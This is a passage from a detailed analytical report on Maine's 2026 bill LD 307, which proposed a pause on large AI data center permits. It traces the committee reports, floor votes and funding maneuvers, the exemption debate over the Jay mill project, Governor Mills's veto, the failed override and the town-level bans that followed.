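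This argument was stronger for some of the spending than for the rest. JGT2 had also considered a wood products factory, and almost any new owner or tenant would benefit from the cleanup and demolition. JGT2 and Sentinel most clearly risked losing the money they had spent on the data center design and their agreement. Even without an exemption, some of the permits might have been legally protected as vested rights.

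Gibbs made the same argument for Sanford, writing that some developers had invested "significant time and money in reliance on existing rules". The argument was weaker there because the project had no tenant and, as far as Harrington knew, no permits.

### The arguments against an exemption

#### Favoring one developer

An exemption for Jay alone would have rewarded the developer whose project had the governor's attention. Another former mill town with a similar building would have had to wait until November 2027. By then, Jay might have signed up the customers both towns wanted. House members raised this concern about rural communities during the debate on H-969.

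Committee Amendment B partly addressed this objection by setting the same conditions for every project, so Loring and Jay could both have applied. But its deadline for site control and grid capacity still favored developers that had started early. Some such advantage is hard to avoid, since the purpose of an exemption for existing projects is to treat them differently from new ones.

#### Defeating the purpose of the study

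The Coordination Council was supposed to recommend rules before Maine approved any large data centers. Exempting Jay would have let one of the biggest proposals in the state go ahead before the council made its recommendations. Senator Nicole Grohoski argued during the Senate debate that Maine did not yet have the right regulations to ensure a data center would be at least neutral for everyone it affected. If she was right, the Jay project needed those regulations most, because it was the large project closest to being built.

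Supporters of an exemption could reply that the PUC would examine the project before it went ahead. Under Committee Amendment B, JGT2 would have had to prove several things that McDonald had only asserted in public, including available grid capacity and its ability to finance the project. The Jay project faced less scrutiny after the veto, when it needed only the ordinary permits and utility arrangements. The commission could also have imposed conditions that other developers might later have had to meet.

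But the PUC would have had to decide before the council finished its work, so it could not have applied any rules the council later recommended on wholesale prices, disclosure or community benefits. The amendment did not require exempt projects to comply with such rules later, either. A narrower exemption could have let the Jay project proceed if it accepted any new ratepayer protections the Legislature adopted in 2027. This would have preserved more of the study's value, but it would also have left Sentinel with some of the uncertainty that made it nervous about the pause.

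## From an empty draft to three committee reports

For its first year, LD 307 had no working provisions. The House received it on January 30, 2025, as "An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities and Technology", a title that included the name of the committee that would handle it. The bill was a concept draft that proposed only to "update certain laws" on those subjects, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.

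A concept draft is a placeholder bill. Its sponsor files a title and a sentence or two by the deadline for new bills and supplies the full text later as an amendment. The committee tabled LD 307, or postponed a decision on it, at a work session in May 2025. The Legislature carried the bill over twice that year, so it was still pending when the 2026 session began.

This was useful because Maine's constitution limits new bills in the second year of each two-year Legislature mostly to budget matters and emergencies, but doesn't restrict bills carried over from the first year. Sachs, the committee's House chair, could therefore use LD 307 to respond to things that happened after she filed it. The Wiscasset inquiry became public in September 2025, and the Lewiston plan in December.

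But outsiders cannot tell what such a bill will become, so a developer reading the list of bills in 2025 would have had no reason to follow this one. Even on March 24, 2026, the Maine House of Representatives' *House Calendar* (2026) listed it under its original title, because the House had not yet adopted an amendment with a new one.

### The Task Force's recommendation

An earlier study had raised the idea of a state plan for data centers. In December 2024, Mills created a 21-member Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which delivered its report in October 2025. Most of its 34 recommendations were about jobs, schools, health care and the government's own use of AI. One proposed that the state develop "a structured approach" to AI-related development projects such as data centers, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*, from the Office of Governor Janet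 Mills.

Sachs did not mention the Task Force in her written testimony on February 5. But after Mills announced the veto in April, Sachs said the group had told Maine to develop a "playbook" for new data center projects and that LD 307 "would have done exactly that". She said Mills was rejecting the advice of her own task force, according to Maine House Democrats' *Sachs issues statement on governor's decision to veto bill*.

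That description fits the council but is a stretch for the pause. A structured approach to projects does not require halting permits, and on energy, the Maine AI Task Force's *Full Report Draft* (2025) recommended that the state keep strengthening its broadband and energy infrastructure "to prepare for AI's impacts". The draft did describe one earlier pause. In June 2023, the state's information technology office barred executive branch agencies from using generative AI for six months, later extended to nine, while it studied the risks. It published rules for the technology by early 2024. LD 307 eventually followed the same sequence, although limiting state employees' software does not put private investment at risk.

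### The February 5 hearing

The text discussed at the public hearing had circulated on January 30, 2026, six days before the hearing and exactly a year after the bill was filed. It was a resolve, a type of Maine law that usually deals with a temporary matter and does not become part of the permanent statutes. It would only have created the council.

Sachs told the committee that the council was "not about accelerating or discouraging development". She wanted agencies, utilities, towns, unions and consumer advocates to examine the effects of AI data centers "before decisions are made and commitments are locked in". She said local officials are often the first to hear from a developer and may lack the technical help to judge a project's effects on housing, water and local services. She also wanted the council to consider whether to prohibit nondisclosure agreements.

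FastDemocracy's *An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities And Technology* lists 31 written submissions for the hearing, some from the same people. The submissions came from state agencies, both large utilities, business and environmental groups, unions, AARP Maine and residents of several towns, but none came from a data center company.

#### State agencies and utilities

The Department of Energy Resources supported the bill partly because it thought Maine had time. Its legislative liaison, Caroline Colan (2026), described development pressure as modest in *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee* and said the council could finish its work "in advance of substantial interest in the Maine market". She said the Task Force had not looked deeply into energy but had identified questions for further study, including power supply, grid connections, ratepayer protections and siting.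 She also said that changing forecasts, the private sector's lead in development and overlapping local, state, regional and federal authority made planning harder.

Most (2026) told the committee in *Testimony in Support LD 307* that the Office of the Public Advocate also supported the council. Sanborn, who leads the office, had already raised concerns in December about how data centers might affect electricity bills.

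Central Maine Power, the larger of the two investor-owned utilities, expected to have a seat on the council. In Bowman (2026), *Testimony in Support of LD 307*, the company offered to identify grid upgrades that data centers might need and to help prevent unintended costs for existing customers. Kathleen Bowman, a vice president, said the right time to start was "before projects are fully proposed or permitted". The utility had a direct interest because it would connect any large data center in its territory and could earn money on new lines, but the council would also have recommended how to divide the cost.

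#### Business, labor and environmental groups

Ashley Luszczki submitted testimony for the Maine State Chamber of Commerce before the pause was added to the bill. The business objection that lasted through the session was to the pause. On March 30, the Chamber's *Weekly Legislative Update* (2026) warned that a moratorium would signal that Maine did not welcome data centers. The *Weekly Advocacy Update* had made the same point in almost identical words in February.

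Unions wanted the study to leave room for new construction. In *Maine Labor Climate Council testimony in support of LD 307*, Scott Cuddy, speaking for a coalition of 16 unions, asked lawmakers to remember that construction workers "need to build things to work" when the study council reported back. He said construction is one of the last jobs that offers someone with only a high school diploma good pay, health insurance and a decent retirement. He also acknowledged the complaints in other states about electricity prices and water.

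The most detailed requests came from the Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group with nearly 20,000 members and supporters. Its climate and clean energy director, Shapiro (2026), in *Testimony in Support of LD 307*, wanted the state to treat AI data centers as a separate class of electricity customer. Minnesota had recently ordered its utility regulator to create such a class, so that other ratepayers would not bear the cost of serving data centers. Jack Shapiro also proposed that each project:

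- undergo a full analysis of its effect on ratepayers and pay for its own grid upgrades
- supply all of its electricity from new renewable sources, on or off the site
- analyze its greenhouse gas emissions, including those from diesel backup generators
- operate without nondisclosure agreements and sign a community benefits agreement
- pay fair wages during construction and operation

Shapiro thought Maine could be demanding because technology companies in other states were paying far above market prices for energy. That argument is strongest for developers who particularly want to be in Maine. Costly power and distance from users had already kept most developers away, and a company facing all of these conditions could build somewhere else.

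Near the end of his testimony, Shapiro suggested that the committee consider a moratorium on approving projects "over a certain size" until these protections were in place. He reasoned that a pause would do little harm because nobody was currently proposing a large AI data center in Maine. Colan had concluded from much the same premise that the state had time to plan.

### Adding the pause

Sachs proposed the pause at the work session on February 12. Harrington objected, and revealed the Sanford project, which its developers had not announced. This contradicted the assumption, shared at the hearing a week earlier, that no large project was on the way.

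Sachs told Bloomberg Government in April that she hoped the process would "encourage any project to engage with communities", while Harrington saw an investment in his district that the Legislature was about to stop.

The pause was added after the February 5 public hearing, the only one in FastDemocracy's record of the committee stage, so it never had a hearing of its own. The public can attend a work session but normally speaks only if the committee asks. A company planning a large data center had little reason to testify at the February hearing, when the bill was to create a study group.

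It also means that much of the testimony for LD 307 is poor evidence of support for the version that both chambers later enacted. Central Maine Power and the Department of Energy Resources had endorsed a council but not a ban on permits, and the department's view that Maine had time to plan could just as easily have been a reason to leave the ban out.

In the committee's defense, Shapiro had raised a moratorium at the hearing, although his one sentence on it gave no size limit or end date. Members then spent three weeks on the pause and heard from the Sanford developers before they voted. Sachs said in her April statement that "thousands of people" had asked legislators to pause these projects since she brought the bill forward, though many presumably did so after the committee had finished. A second hearing would still have been a better test, because both sides could have responded to the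 same text in public.

Seth Berry, a former House chair of the same committee, wanted the pause. He now runs Our Power, a nonprofit that campaigns for public control of energy. "There are just so many unknowns," Berry told the Daily Yonder, in an article that The Maine Monitor republished. He wanted to slow down and study data centers, "preferably as a region", though the Maine Legislature could not order a regional study.

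### Three more work sessions

On February 19, the committee mostly discussed Sanford and whether the project might qualify for an exemption. An amendment to Sachs's bill with the same date set out the council's goals, and the council had by then gained a seat for tribal interests. The committee planned to meet again on February 24, but LegiScan records no session until March 4, when members tabled the bill again before voting the next day.

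By the time of the vote, the draft had a shorter pause but no exemption for Sanford.

Harrington was angry about this. He called the bill "a solution in search of a problem" and said that it would not stop data centers elsewhere in the country, and that Maine would lose a chance to host one "using clean energy". He then accused Sachs of pursuing "a personal vendetta because of one comment I made", the Sun Journal reported.

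The order of events does not fit that accusation well. If the comment was his objection on February 12, Sachs had already proposed the pause by then, and it later became shorter. His complaint is stronger if he meant the exemption, since members had discussed one in February and the majority's text left it out. But some members gave reasons unrelated to him. Kessler said he had wanted to give the Sanford project "a fair shake" but grew more concerned as he learned about it. The claim about clean energy was also questionable, because the campus planned to run on natural gas for at least its first few years.

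Representative Valli Geiger, a Democrat from Rockland, said she was disappointed by the idea that anyone would bring a bill just to upset a colleague. She argued against data centers, saying that most people do not want them nearby, that they use enormous amounts of electricity, and that they "equal very few jobs once construction is over".

The committee voted eight days before the Bangor Daily News first reported the plan for the mill in Jay, and nobody in these exchanges was arguing about that project. Members had settled their positions on exemptions with Sanford in mind. The Jay project would have been harder to turn down because it had an existing building and a company ready to move in.

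### Who signed each report

The Sun Journal reported the March 5 vote as 8–5 along party lines, while FastDemocracy shows 11 members in favor and 2 against. The House Calendar explains the difference by listing the members who signed each of the three reports the committee filed on March 20.

| Report | Recommendation | Senators | Representatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass with Committee Amendment A | Lawrence, Grohoski | Sachs, Geiger, Kessler, Runte, Warren, Webb | 8 |
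| B | Pass with Committee Amendment B | Harrington | Foster, Wadsworth | 3 |
| C | Ought not to pass | None | McIntyre, Paul | 2 |

All eight Democrats signed Report A, and the five Republicans split between Reports B and C. The 11–2 count combines A and B because both recommended passing some version of the bill. The 8–5 count combines B and C because neither group supported the majority's version. Both counts are correct, but 8–5 better reflects the politics because it matches the party split.

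The larger figure makes the pause look more popular with Republicans than it was. Harrington had spent three weeks attacking the pause, yet he signed a report that recommended it with a way for some projects to be exempted. He probably expected the Democrats to pass a moratorium anyway and wanted one that Sanford might survive. Foster, who opposed any moratorium, also signed Report B.

Grohoski and Representative Mathew McIntyre, a Republican from Lowell, were the two legislators who had served on both the committee and the AI Task Force. Both had praised the Task Force's recommendations when it released its report, but they signed opposing committee reports on the bill. Grohoski signed Report A, and McIntyre, who had said the state must seize opportunities while responding "swiftly and decisively" to hazards, signed Report C.

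None of the three reports recommended the version of the bill that had gone to the public hearing. Reports A and B each combined the council with a pause, and Report C rejected both. A legislator who wanted only the study, which is what Mills later ordered, would have had to amend one of the committee's texts on the floor.

### What a divided report meant on the floor

When a committee unanimously supports a bill, the House can put it on the consent calendar, where it may pass without debate. A bill with a divided report can't go on that calendar, because members first have to choose which report to accept. If a motion to accept one report fails, members can move to accept another. Accepting Report C in both chambers would have killed the bill.

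Disagreement was normal for the energy committee. By a count of the Maine Legislature's digest, 20 of the committee's 27 bills in 2026 had divided reports. Only LD 307 and two others split three ways. Those two, on power line planning and broadband agencies, became law.

Democrats controlled both chambers, so Report A, the majority's text, could pass without any Republican votes if most Democrats supported it. A two-thirds vote would need Republican support, and no Republican on the committee had signed Report A.

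The three reports reached the House floor on March 24. Sachs moved to table the bill before members had accepted any of them, and the House agreed.

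## The floor votes and the money, March 26 to April 14, 2026

The House took up LD 307 again on March 26, two days after Sachs tabled it. She moved to accept Report A, the Democratic majority's text. Representative Lee of Auburn moved to end debate and vote at once, and Representative Faulkingham of Winter Harbor asked for a division, a head count that does not record names. Members voted 68–55 to keep debating, then accepted Report A, 80–62.

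The bill won five more recorded votes over the next 19 days. The dates and counts below come from LegiScan. The last column shows how many votes make up two-thirds of the members voting, the share required to override a veto.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes | No | Not voting | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept Report A | 80 | 62 | 8 | 95 |
| April 6 | House | Engross the bill | 82 | 62 | 6 | 96 |
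| April 8 | Senate | Accept Report A | 21 | 14 | 0 | 24 |
| April 8 | House | Enact, first vote | 83 | 66 | 1 | 100 |
| April 14 | House | Enact, final vote | 79 | 62 | 9 | 94 |
| April 14 | Senate | Enact | 21 | 13 | 1 | 23 |

Support in the House stayed between 55 and 57 percent of those voting, so the debate seems to have changed few minds. The totals probably varied mostly because different members were absent.

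The longest gap came after the first vote, when Representative Moonen of Portland had the bill tabled before members could adopt Committee Amendment A. It stayed on the House's list of unfinished business until April 6. The House then rejected H-969, the exemption amendment, and engrossed the bill the same day.

The bill moved faster after that, with the session due by law to end on April 15. On April 8 the Senate accepted Report A, suspended its rules to hold the second reading at once, and engrossed the bill. The House enacted it later that day.

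### Why some reports had the bill passing on April 9

On the evening of April 9, Budion reported that lawmakers had given the moratorium "final approval." The same article said the bill was awaiting funding on the Special Appropriations Table, which meant the Senate had not yet enacted it.

By April 9, both chambers had voted for the same text, and the House had held what looked like its last vote. But the bill would have taken $95,000 from the General Fund to support the Coordination Council, so Rotundo moved that day to place it on the table. Even a small cost can send a bill there, and this one was tiny in a state budget of more than $5 billion a year.

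The House first voted to enact the bill on April 8, but lawmakers changed the funding on April 13, so the House had to enact it again on April 14. The Senate held its only enactment vote that same day. Route Fifty's *Maine is set to ban data centers* (2026) gives the correct date for the Senate vote but mistakenly lists April 8 as the date of the House's final vote.

404 Media's *Maine Is Close to Passing a Moratorium on New Datacenters* makes a different mistake, reporting that the Senate approved LD 307 by 19–13 on a Monday night. LD 307 never had a vote with that count. The Maine Senate's *Roll Call #894* (2026) shows a 19–13 vote on Monday, April 6, on LD 713, a separate bill about tax benefits for data centers. The reporter probably confused the two bills.

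### Changing the funding on April 13

By April 11, Rotundo had an amendment ready that would take the cost out of the General Fund. The Maine Legislature approved a fiscal note for it that day. But the Senate had already engrossed the bill, so it first had to reopen the text. LegiScan's history of the bill shows these steps on April 13:

1. Rotundo took the bill off the Special Appropriations Table and moved to suspend the rules so that the Senate could reconsider its engrossment vote.
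2. Senator Stewart of Aroostook, the Republican leader, objected.
3. Rotundo moved instead to commit the bill to the Appropriations Committee, which handles the state budget. The Senate agreed and sent the bill to the House.
4. Speaker Fecteau moved that the House "recede", or back away from its earlier vote, which reopened the text there.
5. Representative Gattine of Westbrook offered House Amendment B (H-1051), which changed the funding. The House adopted it and engrossed the bill again.
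6. Senator Pierce of Cumberland moved that the Senate "recede and concur", meaning that it would drop its own position and accept the House's. The Senate agreed.

Stewart's objection mattered because suspending the rules ordinarily takes two-thirds of the senators present, and the bill had only 21 supporters out of 35. Sending the bill to a committee required only a simple majority.

Formally, the third step sent the bill back for more budget work two days before the session was due to end. It was probably a way around the objection, because once the Senate's position differed from the House's, the House could reopen the text and make the change Rotundo wanted. The House did so the same day, and the bill never went through another committee review.

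The bill-tracking site BillSponsor lists Rotundo's version, S-665, among the bill's amendments, but its history shows no vote to adopt it. The Senate didn't need S-665 because H-1051 made the same change.

### Who would have paid the $95,000

The original $95,000 was a one-time appropriation to the Department of Energy Resources for the budget year starting in July 2026. According to the Maine Legislature's fiscal note, H-1051 removed the appropriation and let the department ask the PUC to reimburse it for supporting the council. The estimated cost stayed the same.

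This would have shifted the cost from taxpayers to utility customers, because utilities normally pass on the charges that fund the PUC.

Even if electricity customers had paid the whole amount, it would have come to less than one cent per megawatt-hour sold in Maine. A home using 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid a one-time charge of about six cents.

Having ratepayers fund a study meant to protect them made some sense. But the council would also have worked on land use, water and economic development, which are less clearly utility customers' responsibility. The change helped mainly because LD 307 no longer had to compete with other bills for General Fund money.

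### The debate over whether to pause at all

Much of the floor debate was about Jay and Sanford. Members also argued over whether Maine needed a pause in the first place.

#### Electricity costs

Senator Mark Lawrence, a York County Democrat who co-chaired the energy committee, pointed to the effect of rising gas and oil prices on electricity costs. He said Maine did not need "an additional risk on energy costs" when it had time to study the subject first, Budion reported. Data centers had not yet raised anyone's electricity bill in Maine.

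Foster replied that people had stoked fears about facilities far larger than any Maine would see. That addresses only part of Lawrence's concern, because even a moderate-sized data center can require costly grid upgrades.

Opponents could also have pointed to a pledge that the Trump administration got large technology companies to sign in March, in which they promised to pay for new power generation for their data centers, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But the pledge was voluntary and the developers in Jay and Sanford were not large technology companies, so Maine would have needed its own rules or contracts to hold them to the same promise.

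#### Whether existing rules were enough

Foster argued in March that data centers already had to follow environmental and local regulations. Grohoski thought those rules were not enough, but she told the Senate that her point was "not that data centers should never happen".

Foster and Grohoski were partly talking about different rules. Foster's argument was sound on the environmental effects of a large new building. But environmental reviews do not decide who pays for a new substation, and the state had not yet decided how to use the PUC's powers over rates and connections for data centers. The commission's inquiry after the veto suggests that Grohoski had identified a real gap.

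Lawmakers could have responded to that gap without banning permits, by telling the PUC to write rules for large customers while other agencies kept reviewing applications. But supporters of the pause worried that some projects would be approved before the rules were ready.

#### Local distrust

Grohoski also addressed people who wanted data centers. Residents were already stopping projects in their towns, and she thought they would continue until the state gave them reason to trust the rules. She said data centers were "not going to happen anyhow" without that work.

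The collapse of the Lewiston plan supported her argument, since the public had only a few days to study the plan. So did the restrictions that several towns adopted after the statewide pause failed. But if towns could stop unwanted projects themselves, a statewide pause was less necessary. It would have mattered mostly where local officials wanted the project, as in Jay, or where the developer needed no local approval.

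Grohoski's prediction depended on people changing their minds once the protections existed. Even well-designed state rules might not have persuaded residents who objected to noise or simply did not want a data center nearby.

#### Jobs and investment

In the Senate debate on April 8, Jeff Timberlake, a Republican from Androscoggin County, said he would not oppose business in "a community that's dying for commerce". "This is all about jobs for me," Foster told the House on April 14, the Sun Journal reported. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce argued more broadly in its letter to Mills that the bill would make Maine "an outlier" and weaken its ability to compete for investment, according to Bloomberg Government.

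Sachs answered by questioning the benefits. She told the House that elsewhere in the country, developers had not delivered the jobs they promised, and the promised "minimal impact" had turned out to be the opposite. In March she had said that Maine embraces new industries but also values stewardship of its land, water and communities.

Her reply was a good reason to check a developer's figures before relying on them. It was a weaker answer to Timberlake, because a town that has lost its main employer may welcome even a disappointing number of jobs if it has no other offers. The better answer was that the pause was temporary and a developer could have applied again in November 2027, although some investors would presumably have gone elsewhere by then.

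The Chamber's concern about reputation is harder to judge. Insurance Journal reported that eleven states were considering measures to halt or restrain data centers, so Maine might not have been an outlier for long. But being first would have given companies an easy reason to consider another state.

#### Dirtier power elsewhere

Harrington argued that the pause could harm the environment. Companies would build the same data centers in states that got 70 percent of their power from coal, he said, and Maine would be "the tailpipe for that". He was referring to pollution from power plants to the west, since Maine is downwind of much of the country. Carbon dioxide from those plants would also affect Maine, because it warms the global climate wherever it is released.

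The argument works if a rejected project moves to a coal-heavy state. Only a few states rely on coal that much, and Virginia, the largest data center market, gets most of its electricity from natural gas and nuclear plants. Harrington's example, the Sanford campus, was less clean than the comparison suggested because it was to start on natural gas, though gas still produces much less carbon dioxide than coal.

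Other critics, including industry groups, expected the pause to push projects into neighboring states, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*. New England's power plants burn almost no coal, so a data center in New Hampshire would not have brought the pollution Harrington described. But it would have bought power from the same wholesale market as Maine's utilities, so Mainers could have paid higher electricity prices while another state collected the property tax.

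Supporters had no complete answer to this, because one state cannot control demand across a regional market. They could reply that building the project in Maine would not have prevented the higher wholesale price, and might have added the cost of local grid upgrades. Whether Maine benefited overall would have depended on the tax revenue, the jobs and who paid for the upgrades, which the council was supposed to examine.

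### How bipartisan the support was

After the final votes, Sachs thanked legislators for "strong, bipartisan support", according to Maine House Democrats. The caucus had already called the 82–62 House vote "bipartisan" in an earlier press release.

The description was accurate but generous in the House. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 736* (2026) lists each member's vote on April 6. At least seven of the 82 supporters were Republicans: David Boyer, John Eder, Robert Foley, Tracy Quint, Tiffany Strout, William Tuell and David Woodsome. Records from Plural Policy, Vote Smart and PRIA (2026), which track legislators and their votes, list their party affiliations.

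Those seven were about a tenth of the 73 House Republicans. All four House Republicans on the energy committee voted no. Two of them, Foster and Nathan Wadsworth, had signed the report recommending a pause with exemptions but opposed the bill once the exemptions were gone.

The bill did not need Republican votes to pass. If all seven had voted no on April 6, it would still have won, 75–69.

Some Republicans must also have supported the bill at enactment. With 73 Republicans in the 151-seat House, the other members could have cast at most 78 votes. The bill received 83 votes on April 8, so at least five Republicans voted for it that day. It received 79 on April 14, so at least one Republican voted for it then, and probably more, because nine members were absent.

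| Final vote, April 14 | Most votes possible without Republicans | Votes for the bill | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 78 | 79 | At least one Republican in favor |
| Senate | 21 | 21 | Possibly no Republicans in favor |

The Senate had 20 Democrats, 14 Republicans and one independent, Rick Bennett. The 21–14 count in the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #906* (2026) matches a party-line vote with Bennett joining the Democrats. On April 14, Timberlake had an excused absence and the opposition fell by one to 13, according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026). The totals alone do not prove how each senator voted, but they fit Route Fifty's account, which mentions some bipartisan support in the House and none in the Senate.

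Insurance Journal noted that the parties' positions on data centers were less settled nationally. In Maine, the bill appealed to a few Republicans but not to most of the party.

### How far the bill was from two-thirds

Legislators had reason to think about a veto before their final votes. On April 10, at a budget signing in Bangor, Mills said she had "mixed feelings about data centers" and that "Jay needs those jobs", the Sun Journal reported. The bill the House enacted four days later had no exemption for Jay.

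The bill was 15 votes short of two-thirds in the House and two short in the Senate. With the same members voting, a two-thirds majority in the House would have required nearly a quarter of the bill's 62 opponents there to switch sides.

Absences could also have changed the result, because an override depends on the number of members voting. If all 79 House supporters had voted the same way again, at least 23 of the 62 opponents would have had to be absent for the override to succeed. In the Senate, three absent opponents would have been enough.

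Better attendance alone would not have saved the bill. It received its highest House total, 83 votes, on April 8, when only one member was absent, but two-thirds would have been 100. If seven of those 83 supporters were Republicans and the 17 additional votes also had to come from their party, Sachs would have needed about a third of House Republicans instead of the tenth who supported the bill.

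The Senate looked much closer, but the House had to vote first. Its override attempt failed on April 29, so the Senate never voted.

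## The governor's veto, the failed override and what followed

Maine Public reported on April 13 that Mills wanted an exemption for the Jay project in return for her support. The next day, both chambers enacted the bill without one. JURIST described Mills as somewhat supportive of a moratorium but wavering over the missing exemption. She vetoed the bill on Friday, April 24. If it reached her on the day of the votes, that was the ninth of the ten days she had to act.

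A Maine governor can change dollar amounts in a spending bill but has to accept or reject the rest as the Legislature wrote it. Mills therefore could not sign the pause and exempt Jay on her own.

### The veto letter

In her letter to the Legislature, published by her office, Mills agreed with most of the bill. She supported the council's goals and promised to create a similar body by executive order. She called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. But she objected that the bill made no allowance for Jay.

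Her case for the Jay data center was mainly about the town. She called the mill's closure "devastating" and noted that earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed and that local officials and the regional chamber of commerce wanted the project. The mill made up an estimated 22 percent of Jay's tax base when it closed, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Mills also argued that reusing the mill's infrastructure would protect ratepayers.

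Mills wrote in the letter that the Jay project and any other proposed data center would have to meet Maine's "stringent and comprehensive environmental permitting standards", along with rules on traffic, noise and utility service. This fits poorly with the rest of the letter, because if those standards were enough, the environmental case for a pause was weaker everywhere in the state, including the places where she said a pause was appropriate.

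The veto also went much further than the exemption Mills wanted. An exemption would have let the Jay project proceed and kept the Sanford project on hold until November 2027, but the veto let both proceed. Mills may have thought the practical difference was small, since Sanford had no data center company and Jay was the only large project close to construction, but she did not make that argument in her letter.

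The developer provided better evidence for her claim about ratepayers. According to *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (Budion, 2026), JGT2 would inherit the mill's 82-megawatt agreement with Central Maine Power. McDonald said the utility estimated that the grid could supply up to 200 megawatts there without improvements, and that the agreement would make the data center pay for any upgrades. These terms would protect other customers from the cost of new lines and substations, though not from higher wholesale prices.

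### How supporters of the bill replied

Sachs called the veto "simply wrong." She accepted that it might protect the Jay project but said it put ratepayers, the grid and the environment across the state at risk. She said Mills was "resisting the will of a majority of Maine people."

Seth Berry of Our Power called the concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse". That charge is doubtful, because Mills had asked for the exemption before the final votes and the bill she vetoed did not include it. Berry's group had helped organize nearly 6,880 letters from the public to elected officials. That is a lot for a state bill, but letters from a campaign don't show what most of Maine's 1.4 million people think.

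Maureen Drouin, executive director of Maine Conservation Voters, an environmental group, said Mills was leaving the next governor to rein in large data centers "after they've arrived". Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, welcomed the veto as a sign that Maine was "open for business".

Berry made a prediction as well, Budion reported. He expected Mainers to take up the issue "community by community".

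### The override vote

The vetoed bill went back to the House, where two-thirds of the members voting had to support an override before the Senate could take it up. Members voted on whether the bill should become law "notwithstanding the objections of the Governor", so a yes vote was a vote to override.

The House took up the veto on April 29, the last day of the session, while supporters of the bill lined the State House hallways. Representative Drinkwater of Milford moved to end the debate and vote, but members rejected the motion 70–65, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*. The debate lasted more than an hour.

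#### Sachs's case against the letter

During the debate, Sachs disputed Mills' written statement that the Jay project had "received several permits", according to Budion (2026) in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*. Sachs said she had looked into the permits and found that some were for an earlier project that was not a data center and others had not been issued.

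Mills had also written that Jay had worked for two years on a data center redevelopment. Sachs said town officials learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill. Both accounts may be partly right. JGT2 had first pursued a wood products factory, so the town could have spent two years working to redevelop the site but only a few months on a data center.

Sachs said she had asked Mills several times for a meeting, or at least for details behind the project's promises, and had received neither. She said the people of Jay deserved "facts, not promises". Her father had worked at the mill there, and most of her family still lived in the area.

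#### The other speakers

Representative Daniel Ankeles, a Democrat from Brunswick, warned that without the bill "our electric bills will take further damage". The warning overstated the evidence, because data centers had not yet raised Maine's electricity prices. Ankeles said "This is not over" and blamed corporate lobbyists for the position lawmakers were in.

Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican from Winter Harbor, said data centers were important to the economy and national security because the country's enemies would keep building them. National security is a reason for the United States to have data centers, but it doesn't show that Maine needed to approve large ones before November 2027.

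#### The count

The House voted 72–65 in favor of overriding the veto, 20 votes short of the 92 needed for a two-thirds majority of the 137 members voting. The bill died without a Senate vote on the override.

| House vote | April 14, enactment | April 29, override | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 79 | 72 | −7 |
| No | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| Absent | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| Votes needed | 71 | 92 | +21 |

The bill lost seven votes in 15 days, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell whether any members switched sides. The same totals could have resulted if seven supporters were absent on April 29 and three of the nine members who missed the earlier vote returned and voted no. A few supporters may also have switched out of deference to Mills or because of the arguments about Jay.

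The override would have failed even if all 13 absent members had voted for it. The count would have been 85–65, short of the 100 votes needed for two-thirds of 150. Sachs needed opponents to change sides, but the bill had no more support than when it first reached the floor about five weeks earlier.

### The tax law that Mills signed

On April 23, the day before she vetoed the pause, Mills signed LD 713, a bill on data center tax benefits. The bill became chapter 768 of Maine's public laws, according to PRIA's *An Act to Exclude Data Centers from the Business Equipment Tax Exemption*.

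Under the law, equipment in a new data center no longer qualifies for the state's property tax exemption for business equipment. Services performed at a data center, such as data processing and software work, no longer qualify for credits under the Dirigo Business Incentives program. The law's title also calls for the Department of Economic and Community Development to study financial incentives for data centers.

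The equipment rule applies to any data center that begins operations on or after August 1, 2026. Under the law, a data center begins operations when it has working computers and network equipment and is providing services. Preparing the site, building and installing equipment do not count, so a developer could not keep the exemption by starting construction in July.

PRIA lists no minimum size for these rules, so in that respect they are broader than the pause. In March, the Loring developer expected to open about six months after completing its financing, which suggested a fall opening, after the cutoff. Its first 2 megawatts could therefore lose a tax benefit, even though Sachs had designed the pause not to affect the project. The law makes an exception for computer equipment that is incidental to another main business, such as a factory's server room.

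The equipment rule could matter a great deal for a project as large as Jay's. McDonald thought the computers might cost more than the $550 million in real estate. Taxing them would raise the owner's costs and could bring the town more revenue, unless the extra cost drove the project away.

LD 713, which permanently limits public support for data centers, was no more popular in the legislature than the pause on permits. The House accepted it 75–61 and the Senate 19–13, and a Republican motion in the Senate to kill it failed 14–20. It became law because Mills was willing to sign it, which she did a day before vetoing the pause.

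### Towns adopt their own bans

Berry's prediction came true. Bangor's city council had passed a six-month moratorium on April 13, even before the veto. One councilor cited the lack of a state "policy framework" to help the city write its own rules, Bloomberg Government reported.

By late October, at least 21 municipalities had adopted moratoriums or similar restrictions, according to a Maine Monitor analysis. Eastport, where the underwater data center was proposed, was among the places that acted. Voters in at least eight more towns approved bans on November 3, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Butts lists eight towns that acted in November: Wells, North Berwick, Brownfield, Eliot, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus and Wiscasset.

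North Berwick went furthest, with 78 percent of voters approving a permanent ban. Oss (2026) reports in *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium* that town officials skipped a moratorium because an ordinance on the November ballot could produce a ban sooner. The ban does not apply in neighboring Sanford.

Some towns acted even though they had no data center project to stop. Dover-Foxcroft considered a six-month ban although a data center was unlikely to come there, according to O'Connor (2026), in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*. Bucksport had a more immediate reason to look at its rules. Data center representatives had recently visited the town's former paper mill, and officials were weighing their options, according to Walztoni (2026), in *A data center developer has quietly eyed Bucksport’s former mill site*.

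These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the letters to legislators, and they show that opposition to data centers reached conservative towns, even though most Republican legislators had voted against the pause. But the votes came from only about 30 of Maine's nearly 500 municipalities, and those places chose to hold them. Opinion could be different in a town like Jay that has lost its main employer.

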